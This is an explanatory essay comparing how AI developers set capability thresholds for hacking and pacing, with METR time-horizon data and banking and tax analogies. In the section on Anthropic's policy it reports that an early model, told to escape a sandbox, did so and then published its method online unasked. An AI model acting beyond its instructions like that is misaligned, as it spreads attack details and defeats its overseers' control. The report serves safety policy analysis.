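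Outside testers found that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the simulation lacked the active defences that many real networks have, and the model failed in a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly patched sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, likewise reports a significant improvement on attacks with many steps.

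On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead, its Project Glasswing programme offered access only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", meaning that defenders get the model first and can repair flaws before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic monitored the partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any automatically, because a defender looking for flaws asks many of the same questions as an attacker.

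### Seven months ahead of trend

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some reviewers had rated the two models equal, either because they had results only for an early version of Mythos Preview or because both models scored near the maximum on their tests.

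Epoch AI could not say how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in usage credits, so people were searching much harder, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, one of the world's most heavily checked pieces of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered.

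A company that had scheduled its hacking safeguards for the date when the exploitation trend predicted this level of skill would have had them ready in about November 2026, seven months late.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Abilities other than hacking also grew faster than expected. METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure reflects hacking skill only in part.

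As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, the fitted curve has k = 1 and h = 4 hours. Success can still vary a lot among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

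When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time for 2025 was about 135 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's latest estimate was about 3.6 months.

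| Estimate made in | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. At the rate of one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but the best public models had reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

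Forecasters who started later did better. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours suggests that the forecast was close, although METR had since changed the tasks. Even the old trend, applied to January 2026's five-hour horizon, would have given nearly 20 hours by December. A rule-maker who updates the starting point every year can therefore make fairly accurate forecasts even with a somewhat wrong growth rate.

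### Why the measurements are getting worse

METR needs longer tasks to measure better models, but long tasks are expensive to test on people. In January 2026, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Its earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

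METR's November update included longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives two of the results, citing *MIT Technology Review*. METR's staff found none of the new AI tests that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program cannot grade such work, so each measurement takes experts' time.

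Two statistical checks suggest how far a rule could rely on the measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

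At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. If a law imposed duties at a horizon of, say, 40 hours, they might begin four months early or late. A duty triggered by the growth rate would be less affected by that error, but a regulator could not learn from the growth rate which dangerous tasks a model could now do.

### A danger missing from Anthropic's policy

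Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", and version 3.0 removed that reference without explanation. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a word the policy reserves for extreme harms such as threats to human existence or the breakdown of global systems. Anthropic's separate framework for its legal duties sets a much lower bar of more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage, which a large cyberattack could plausibly reach.

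Six weeks after dropping the reference, Anthropic withheld a model from the public, mainly because of its hacking ability. According to the system card, the decision did not stem from the policy's requirements. Anthropic had assessed the model under the policy and found that catastrophic risks remained low, so the policy would have allowed a general release with the usual protections against biological misuse.

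The restriction therefore depended on the judgement of Anthropic's managers. They said they imposed it because the skills that help defenders repair software would also help attackers if everyone had them. Business caution may also have contributed, since a wave of attacks carried out with its model would have damaged the company. Anthropic acted before release, and its response was stricter than anything its policy then required for a listed danger.

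But because there was no threshold, Anthropic had not said in advance what would make it restrict a model or end the restriction. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released a still more capable model in two forms. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. The April system card had described a plan for such safeguards, which would block clearly harmful requests and most high-risk requests that have some legitimate uses. Anthropic had set no standard for how much time defenders needed, so outsiders could not check whether nine weeks was enough.

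Anthropic also did not quickly add the danger of hacking to its policy. Its notes on the next two revisions, versions 3.2 and 3.3, mention no threshold for it.

Withholding a model from the public also doesn't restrict its use inside the company. Anthropic's staff had worked with early versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement. In one test, a researcher told an early version to break out of a sandbox. It did so and then, without being asked, published details of its method on several websites. Anthropic had foreseen some danger of this sort and, for the first time with any model, had held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use.

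### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI did have thresholds for hacking. Its Preparedness Framework, introduced in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. For each danger, a model is rated High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

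Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High for hacking if it removes a bottleneck that limits attacks today, for example by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches Critical if it can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. OpenAI kept a form of the pause commitment that Anthropic gave up, but only for Critical models.

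OpenAI prepared for its models to reach High in hacking before it had firm evidence that any had. In December 2025 it said it would plan as if each new model might reach that level. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High while acknowledging that it had no definitive proof the model could automate an attack from start to finish. The safeguards included automated monitoring, sending some suspicious requests to a weaker model, and giving fuller access to security professionals who verified their identity. In April OpenAI also classified GPT-5.5 as High, below Critical.

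OpenAI therefore had a public level and working safeguards two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The weak point of its design is that the High level is broad. It covers both GPT-5.3-Codex and the more capable GPT-5.5, so OpenAI has no new duty after a large gain within the level unless it decides that the existing safeguards are no longer adequate.

Mythos Preview shows how hard OpenAI's Critical threshold would be to apply. Anthropic says the model finds unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and in many cases turns them into attacks, which comes close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. The outside testers' results suggest a lower rating, since the early version failed against the patched sandbox and the industrial simulation, but a later test weakened that evidence. According to Epoch AI, the AI Security Institute reported that the April version completed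 the institute's hardest attack simulation in three of ten attempts, and that no other model had completed it. If OpenAI had built this model, it would have had to either halt development or defend a rating below Critical despite conflicting results.

### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The 2025 framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this, and conclude that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

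OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause. Anthropic, its most obvious rival, gave it no grounds to do so in April, because it withheld its most dangerous model. Open-weight models may still provide grounds, because anyone who downloads one can usually remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that these models lagged closed ones by six to seven months, so the best of them was about as good at hacking as the closed models of March or April. By then, OpenAI was already treating its own as High. The factual condition may therefore already be met, or nearly met. OpenAI would find it harder to show that the ability is really High, because it gave its own model that label without definitive proof.

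Google DeepMind's policy also says that its adoption of the listed measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but it sets no comparable tests for relaxing them. Unlike that policy and Anthropic's earlier exception for reckless rivals, OpenAI's clause requires the company to remain safer than the rival it cites, so two companies could not both use such a clause to match each other's reductions in safeguards indefinitely.

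### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. For hacking, the level is roughly the point at which a model helps enough with major attacks to cause severe additional harm. The company sets an alert threshold below each critical level and runs early-warning tests to see whether a model has crossed it. If a model has, the company assesses it more closely and plans a response, but crossing the alert threshold does not by itself require the company to withhold the model.

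The alert has to leave enough room for a model to improve before the next round of tests. The first version of the framework aimed to run tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute takes almost nine months to rise sixfold at the 12-fold yearly growth in the first worked example, and five and a half months on Epoch AI's faster central estimates. A seven-month jump would use up the shorter margin entirely if hacking ability rose in step with effective compute, which nobody has established.

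In spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking. Google DeepMind said that a later version might reach the critical level within a few months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The forecast was too early. Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 also crossed the alert threshold, but the company judged that neither had reached the critical level.

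An alarm that every new model sets off no longer tells the company how much room is left. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of the hardest challenges in the older set of tests, so Google DeepMind needed a more difficult set to distinguish an alert from the real danger. On one such test, which asks a model to carry out an attack from beginning to end, Epoch AI lists the following scores:

| Model | Complete attacks |
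|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |

The score of zero supported the company's judgement about Gemini 3 Pro. But it gave little basis for predicting when the next model would start to succeed, because a model that narrowly fails to complete an attack and one that is nowhere near completing it both score zero. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, partly avoid this problem when testers also count how many steps of an attack the model completes.

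### How the three designs compare

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking in the policy | No threshold | High and Critical levels | Critical level with an earlier alert |
| Declared by spring 2026 | Nothing under the policy | High for GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 | Alert crossed, critical level not reached |
| Response | No general release for Mythos Preview, then filters on Fable 5 | Monitoring, rerouting and verified access | Faster work on safeguards from 2025 |

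OpenAI and Google DeepMind coped better with the speed of the rise in one sense, because their policies had made them work on hacking safeguards before the sharpest jump. Anthropic also had tests and monitoring for hacking, but it had not published a threshold at which the results would require it to act. Anthropic also had the most capable model, so its stricter response does not prove that it was more cautious than OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which never had to decide in public what to do with a model seven months ahead of trend.

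Listing dangers in advance saves time only if the danger that emerges is on the list. OpenAI keeps a second list of research categories, including long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards, which it studies without attaching High or Critical levels. If one of those abilities jumped as hacking did, OpenAI would, like Anthropic in April, know about the problem but have no agreed response. One duty in Anthropic's policy depends less on a list. When the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it must explain how the new abilities change the report's analysis. It published such an explanation for Mythos Preview, although it had not released the model generally, and gave hacking a separate chapter. A general duty like this makes an unlisted danger public, but someone still has to choose a safeguard.

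When the evidence was uncertain, OpenAI chose to treat a model as High without proof, much as Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Both choices were workable because the safeguards were not too burdensome. Google DeepMind's two-stage design lets it prepare after an alert and impose the full safeguards later, so its response can match the strength of the evidence. But the design needs a second test that remains informative after the first has become too easy.

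Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold is getting harder for every company. Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely on noisy trends and its staff's impressions. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It attributed the unusual jump in ability to specific advances by human researchers. Staff also looked into several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than first reported.

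OpenAI will face the same doubts at its Critical level. Acting on suspicion there could mean halting a model's development, possibly for months, while testers tried to determine whether the model had reached that level, because the available tests would be too easy to settle the question.

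## When progress is slower than expected: unused triggers, false alarms and limits that stay

When OpenAI published its Critical levels in April 2025, none of its models had reached one, and it had not decided what safeguards such a model would need. If progress had then stalled, the levels could have gone unused for years. When a danger comes late or never, people may not build the institutions that a rule against it depends on, because they don't need them yet. If the rule-maker issues a warning and nothing happens, people may be slower to believe the next one. A restriction may also stay in force after the reasons for it have gone.

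AI offers few clear examples of slow progress, since capabilities have mostly improved faster than forecasters expected. In the best-known early alarm, the ability was real but misuse was slow to appear. Banking and tax law provide better records of restrictions that stay too long.

### Triggers that nobody had to use

OpenAI's promise to halt development of any Critical model covered that gap, and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company expected to revise the document before any model reached that level. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards either. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped them, and the company now specifies safeguards only for the next level of capability.

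A company can easily promise a halt while no model is close to the threshold. The promise lets it put off designing the safeguards, but keeping the promise becomes expensive once a model gets close and the safeguards are overdue.

US financial regulators used a trigger before finishing the rules attached to it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, let a council of regulators designate any financial firm other than a bank whose failure could endanger the whole system. The Federal Reserve would then supervise that firm more strictly. The council designated the insurers AIG, MetLife and Prudential and the lender GE Capital. A court struck down MetLife's designation and the council rescinded the other three, all before the Federal Reserve had finished any rules for them. Biden's AI reporting order also ended without a finished rule. The Congressional Research Service's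 *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* (2023) calls the system for designating nonbank firms "effectively defunct". The designations may still have had some effect, because some of the firms shrank or changed their business before they lost the label.

### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and said it would not release the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications". The main worry was that people would use it to produce convincing disinformation cheaply. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the decision as an experiment in responsible disclosure. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that the company released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to study the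 risks and benefits between releases.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey. The full model scored only slightly higher than the previous one, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Other tests were less reassuring. In another Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. A centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a usable detector would probably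 need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

GPT-2 could do roughly what OpenAI had feared, but hardly anyone seemed to be using it that way. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. However, it had been looking for only nine months, during which outsiders had access only to the smaller versions. OpenAI also conceded that it could not know about every threat.

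By the end, the restriction on GPT-2 protected little. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated the model, and other developers released larger language models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a complete example of a staged release, and the last stage came on 5 November (Synced, 2019). The restriction went well, since it delayed other people's research by less than a year and ended when no evidence appeared to justify it.

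The main damage was to OpenAI's credibility. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) found that academic language researchers reacted mostly negatively, and that some accused the company of seeking publicity. The digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also staged the release of a model, approved of the gradual process but told MIT Technology Review he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied in effect that the field needed practice because it had no historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research.

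Some sceptics also accused Anthropic of exaggeration when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It is hard to attribute their doubts to the GPT-2 case, because a company that sells AI gains from attention to its models' power, and people would have had reason to doubt it anyway.

### Dangers that companies took off their lists

OpenAI returned to the fear behind GPT-2 in December 2023, when its first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four dangers to track. The others were hacking, model autonomy, and a group that combined chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological threats to its list of research categories.

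OpenAI had adopted five criteria for tracking a danger. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The company said persuasion did not fit these criteria and largely needed solutions across society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI would deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and by investigating influence operations.

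OpenAI did not argue that its models were unpersuasive, but a model could help swing an election without causing the deaths or economic damage that the company counts as severe harm. Etzioni called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies demoting risks just as their models approached them. An unnamed safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the decision, arguing that persuasion is vaguer than a weapons attack and hard to test before release.

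The defence is partly reasonable. Investigators can see an influence campaign in how people use a model, whereas a laboratory test reveals little about whether the model would change an election. But this doesn't explain why OpenAI removed persuasion altogether. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category, which would have committed it only to keep developing tests and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The company says it still studies persuasion, but it no longer has a level at which the results would oblige it to act.

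OpenAI seems to have moved nuclear threats more because of what it had learned. The expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and the materials are hard to get, so OpenAI could not study the danger properly without the government. It still considered nuclear risks likely to be more severe than radiological ones and prioritized them in its research. It also promised to work with officials on stronger safeguards if a model showed the ability.

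Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy in February 2026 without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That could be a sound conclusion, but outsiders can't check unpublished reasoning. Anthropic also dropped its reference to hacking in the same revision, a decision that looked premature six weeks later.

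### The $50 billion bank threshold

A company can quickly delete a category from its own rules, but Congress took eight years to change the threshold it set for banks in the Dodd-Frank Act. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets had to undergo stress tests, write plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills, and meet other rules stricter than those for smaller banks. The threshold used size as a proxy for the danger a bank posed. Many economists think the danger comes mainly from banks that are too complex or too entangled with others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation*, but total assets are much easier to measure.

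In June 2017 the threshold covered 38 institutions, from JPMorgan Chase, with $2,563 billion in assets, to CIT Group, with $50 billion. Some members of Congress argued that many of the smaller ones posed no danger to the financial system. The researchers found no natural place to draw the line, because each bank was only a little larger than the next. The living-will rule also counted a foreign bank's worldwide assets, so most of the about 130 banks that had to file a plan when it took effect had less than $50 billion in the United States.

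The council of regulators could have recommended a higher threshold at any time, but the threshold stayed at $50 billion until May 2018. Congress then raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion in two stages, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House, according to NYU's *“Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act” is Enacted*. Banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets were freed from most of the rules. The Federal Reserve could still apply the rules case by case to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, but it exempted them from several. The 2019 edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* counts five domestic banks in the lower range and 11 in the higher one.

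Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic, each with more than $100 billion in assets, failed in spring 2023. Regulators used emergency powers to prevent a wider crisis, and the deposit insurance fund was expected to lose tens of billions of dollars. The failures revived the argument over the 2018 law, but the law had little to do with the failures of Signature and First Republic. Neither bank had a holding company, and the stricter rules had not applied to banks without one, whatever their size.

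Silicon Valley Bank is a better case for the critics. It was subject to the stricter rules when it failed, but it had grown so fast that most of them had not yet taken effect for it. Under the old threshold, the rules would have applied to it earlier, at half the size. That might not have saved the bank, but it would have given supervisors more time. By the end of 2023 regulators were proposing new rules for all banks above $100 billion, with or without a holding company. The original threshold was probably too low, and the correction raised it too far.

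### The alternative minimum tax

Congress took much longer to correct the alternative minimum tax. In January 1969 the Treasury Secretary told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax. Congress passed a minimum tax that year and later changed it so that taxpayers calculate a second tax bill, with a large exemption but fewer deductions, and pay whichever is higher.

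Congress did not index the exemption to inflation. Prices rose more than sixfold between 1969 and 2012, so an income of $200,000 in 1969 was equivalent to about $1.25 million in 2012. By then about four million taxpayers owed the tax. Many were families with several children in high-tax states, because the second calculation disallowed deductions for dependants and state taxes.

Congress knew about the problem, and from 2001 it repeatedly raised the exemption for a year or two at a time. Without these increases, roughly 30 million taxpayers would have owed the tax in 2012. Congress indexed the exemption to inflation in January 2013, 43 years after the first minimum tax. One obstacle was that official budget forecasts assumed the temporary increases would lapse. The forecasts therefore included revenue from people Congress had never meant to tax, which made a permanent correction look extremely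 expensive.

US prices took more than four decades after 1969 to rise sixfold. If the compute used in the largest AI training run grows fivefold a year, it rises sixfold in about 14 months.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Some of these errors are harder to avoid because forecasters disagree about the pace of AI. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting contests. One question was about AGI, defined as AI that can outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Others used METR's time horizon, but at 80% success instead of the usual 50%. The table gives each group's median answers, from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

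| Group | Longest horizon by end of 2026 | Horizon of eight hours | AGI, if it comes before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2047 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | – |

The first column was out of date before the survey closed. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR added Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

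The forecasts for AGI also cover a wide range of dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, a 25% chance of it by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so choosing better experts would not remove the uncertainty within each forecast. The same experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as *Live Science* reported.

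People who build AI expect it to progress faster than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The second gap is partly due to different jobs, since AI is unusually good at programming, but everyone was asked the same question about discoveries. A regulator who asks developers when their next model will reach a dangerous level, as the EU's Code of Practice does, will probably get forecasts that are earlier than most.

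Recently, forecasts of fast progress have been more accurate about AI's capabilities, but not always about its use. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares what American businesses told the Census Bureau about their future use of AI with what they did between 2023 and 2026. At first they adopted it more slowly than they had expected, then faster, and recently at about the expected rate. A threshold based on the number of users could therefore have been wrong in both directions within three years.

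On the experts' figures, a legislature that plans to have an oversight body ready by 2050 runs about a one-in-five risk of being at least 11 years late. If it sets the body up now, there is about a 40% chance that AGI will still not have arrived by 2065. A small office that keeps its tests current is a tolerable expense even over a long wait. But a ban or a strict licence places its full burden on people every year that the danger fails to appear, so it needs an expiry date or some other means of ending it from the start.

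## The late-2026 proposals to limit the pace of AI

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for "pacing" frontier AI, which means deliberately choosing how fast it advances. That autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In November, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what pacing would involve, which left supporters and opponents arguing about different things.

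There are several concrete proposals, most of them threshold rules still being designed. They differ mainly in the quantity they would limit: a model's prediction error, its score on tests, the share of a company's chips that goes to research, or the age of the models that help with the research. None is in force as law, so the best available check is to work out how each would have applied to past models and how it would apply under different assumptions about progress.

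### OpenAI's successive limits

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal resembles a series of if-then commitments, except that competitors would share the limits.

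The suggested yardstick came from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards. Developers usually work with its logarithm, called pretraining loss. To calculate it, they give a pretrained model some text that it did not see in training and note the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. They then average over all n tokens:

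loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A better model has a lower loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures loss on part of its internal source code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

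Pachocki argues that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. If so, a regulator who tracks pretraining can track most of what matters. Publishing the figures showed competitors where OpenAI stood, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures was more important.

Loss has a clear advantage over training compute. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. A fixed compute threshold misses a model that better algorithms have brought below it, but a loss limit would still cover that model if it predicted text as well as one trained with more compute. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, earlier than it can run most capability tests.

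### When a loss limit would take effect

Anyone who sets a loss limit still has to forecast when models will reach it, which has recently proved hard. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take about nine years at the earlier rate and about 15 months at the later one.

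Part of that change could be measurement error. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected this, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ord also objected that newer models train more heavily on code, which would give them an advantage on a test made of code. However, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested open-weight models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text and found that the choice of text hardly affected the results. The study could not examine OpenAI's own models.

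If progress is faster than expected, nobody has to amend a loss limit, because models reach it sooner. But the research needed to go past the limit then has to be ready sooner too. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's plan, under which companies would commit not to train a model with a loss below each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. If that research lagged, every company at the limit would have to choose between waiting and breaking its commitment, as Anthropic could have had to under its old pause commitment. With a shared limit, companies would lose less ground to competitors by waiting, but only if they all kept to it.

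Slower progress would do little damage, because no company would reach the limit and none would have to stop.

Choosing the value in the first place is harder. Du (2024) concluded from tests of language models that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss. Pachocki's list of abilities and loss values records what happened. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The window of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess about where the next large change will come.

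### The limit that stops the weaker model

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and published the company's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but raised three objections to using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning, the same stage that adds so little to a count of training operations. Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures for four OpenAI models:

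| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a loss limit of 0.89, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5, which is below that figure, until its safeguards were ready. The limit would not have applied to o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models were gaining roughly 14 points a year before 2026, so 12 points is most of a year's progress. Scores also rose with little change in loss at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

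Loss would have been a poor guide to progress for nearly three years. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. The main source of progress thus changed twice in about four years, and a company that tracked only one source would have missed a great deal while the other was ahead.

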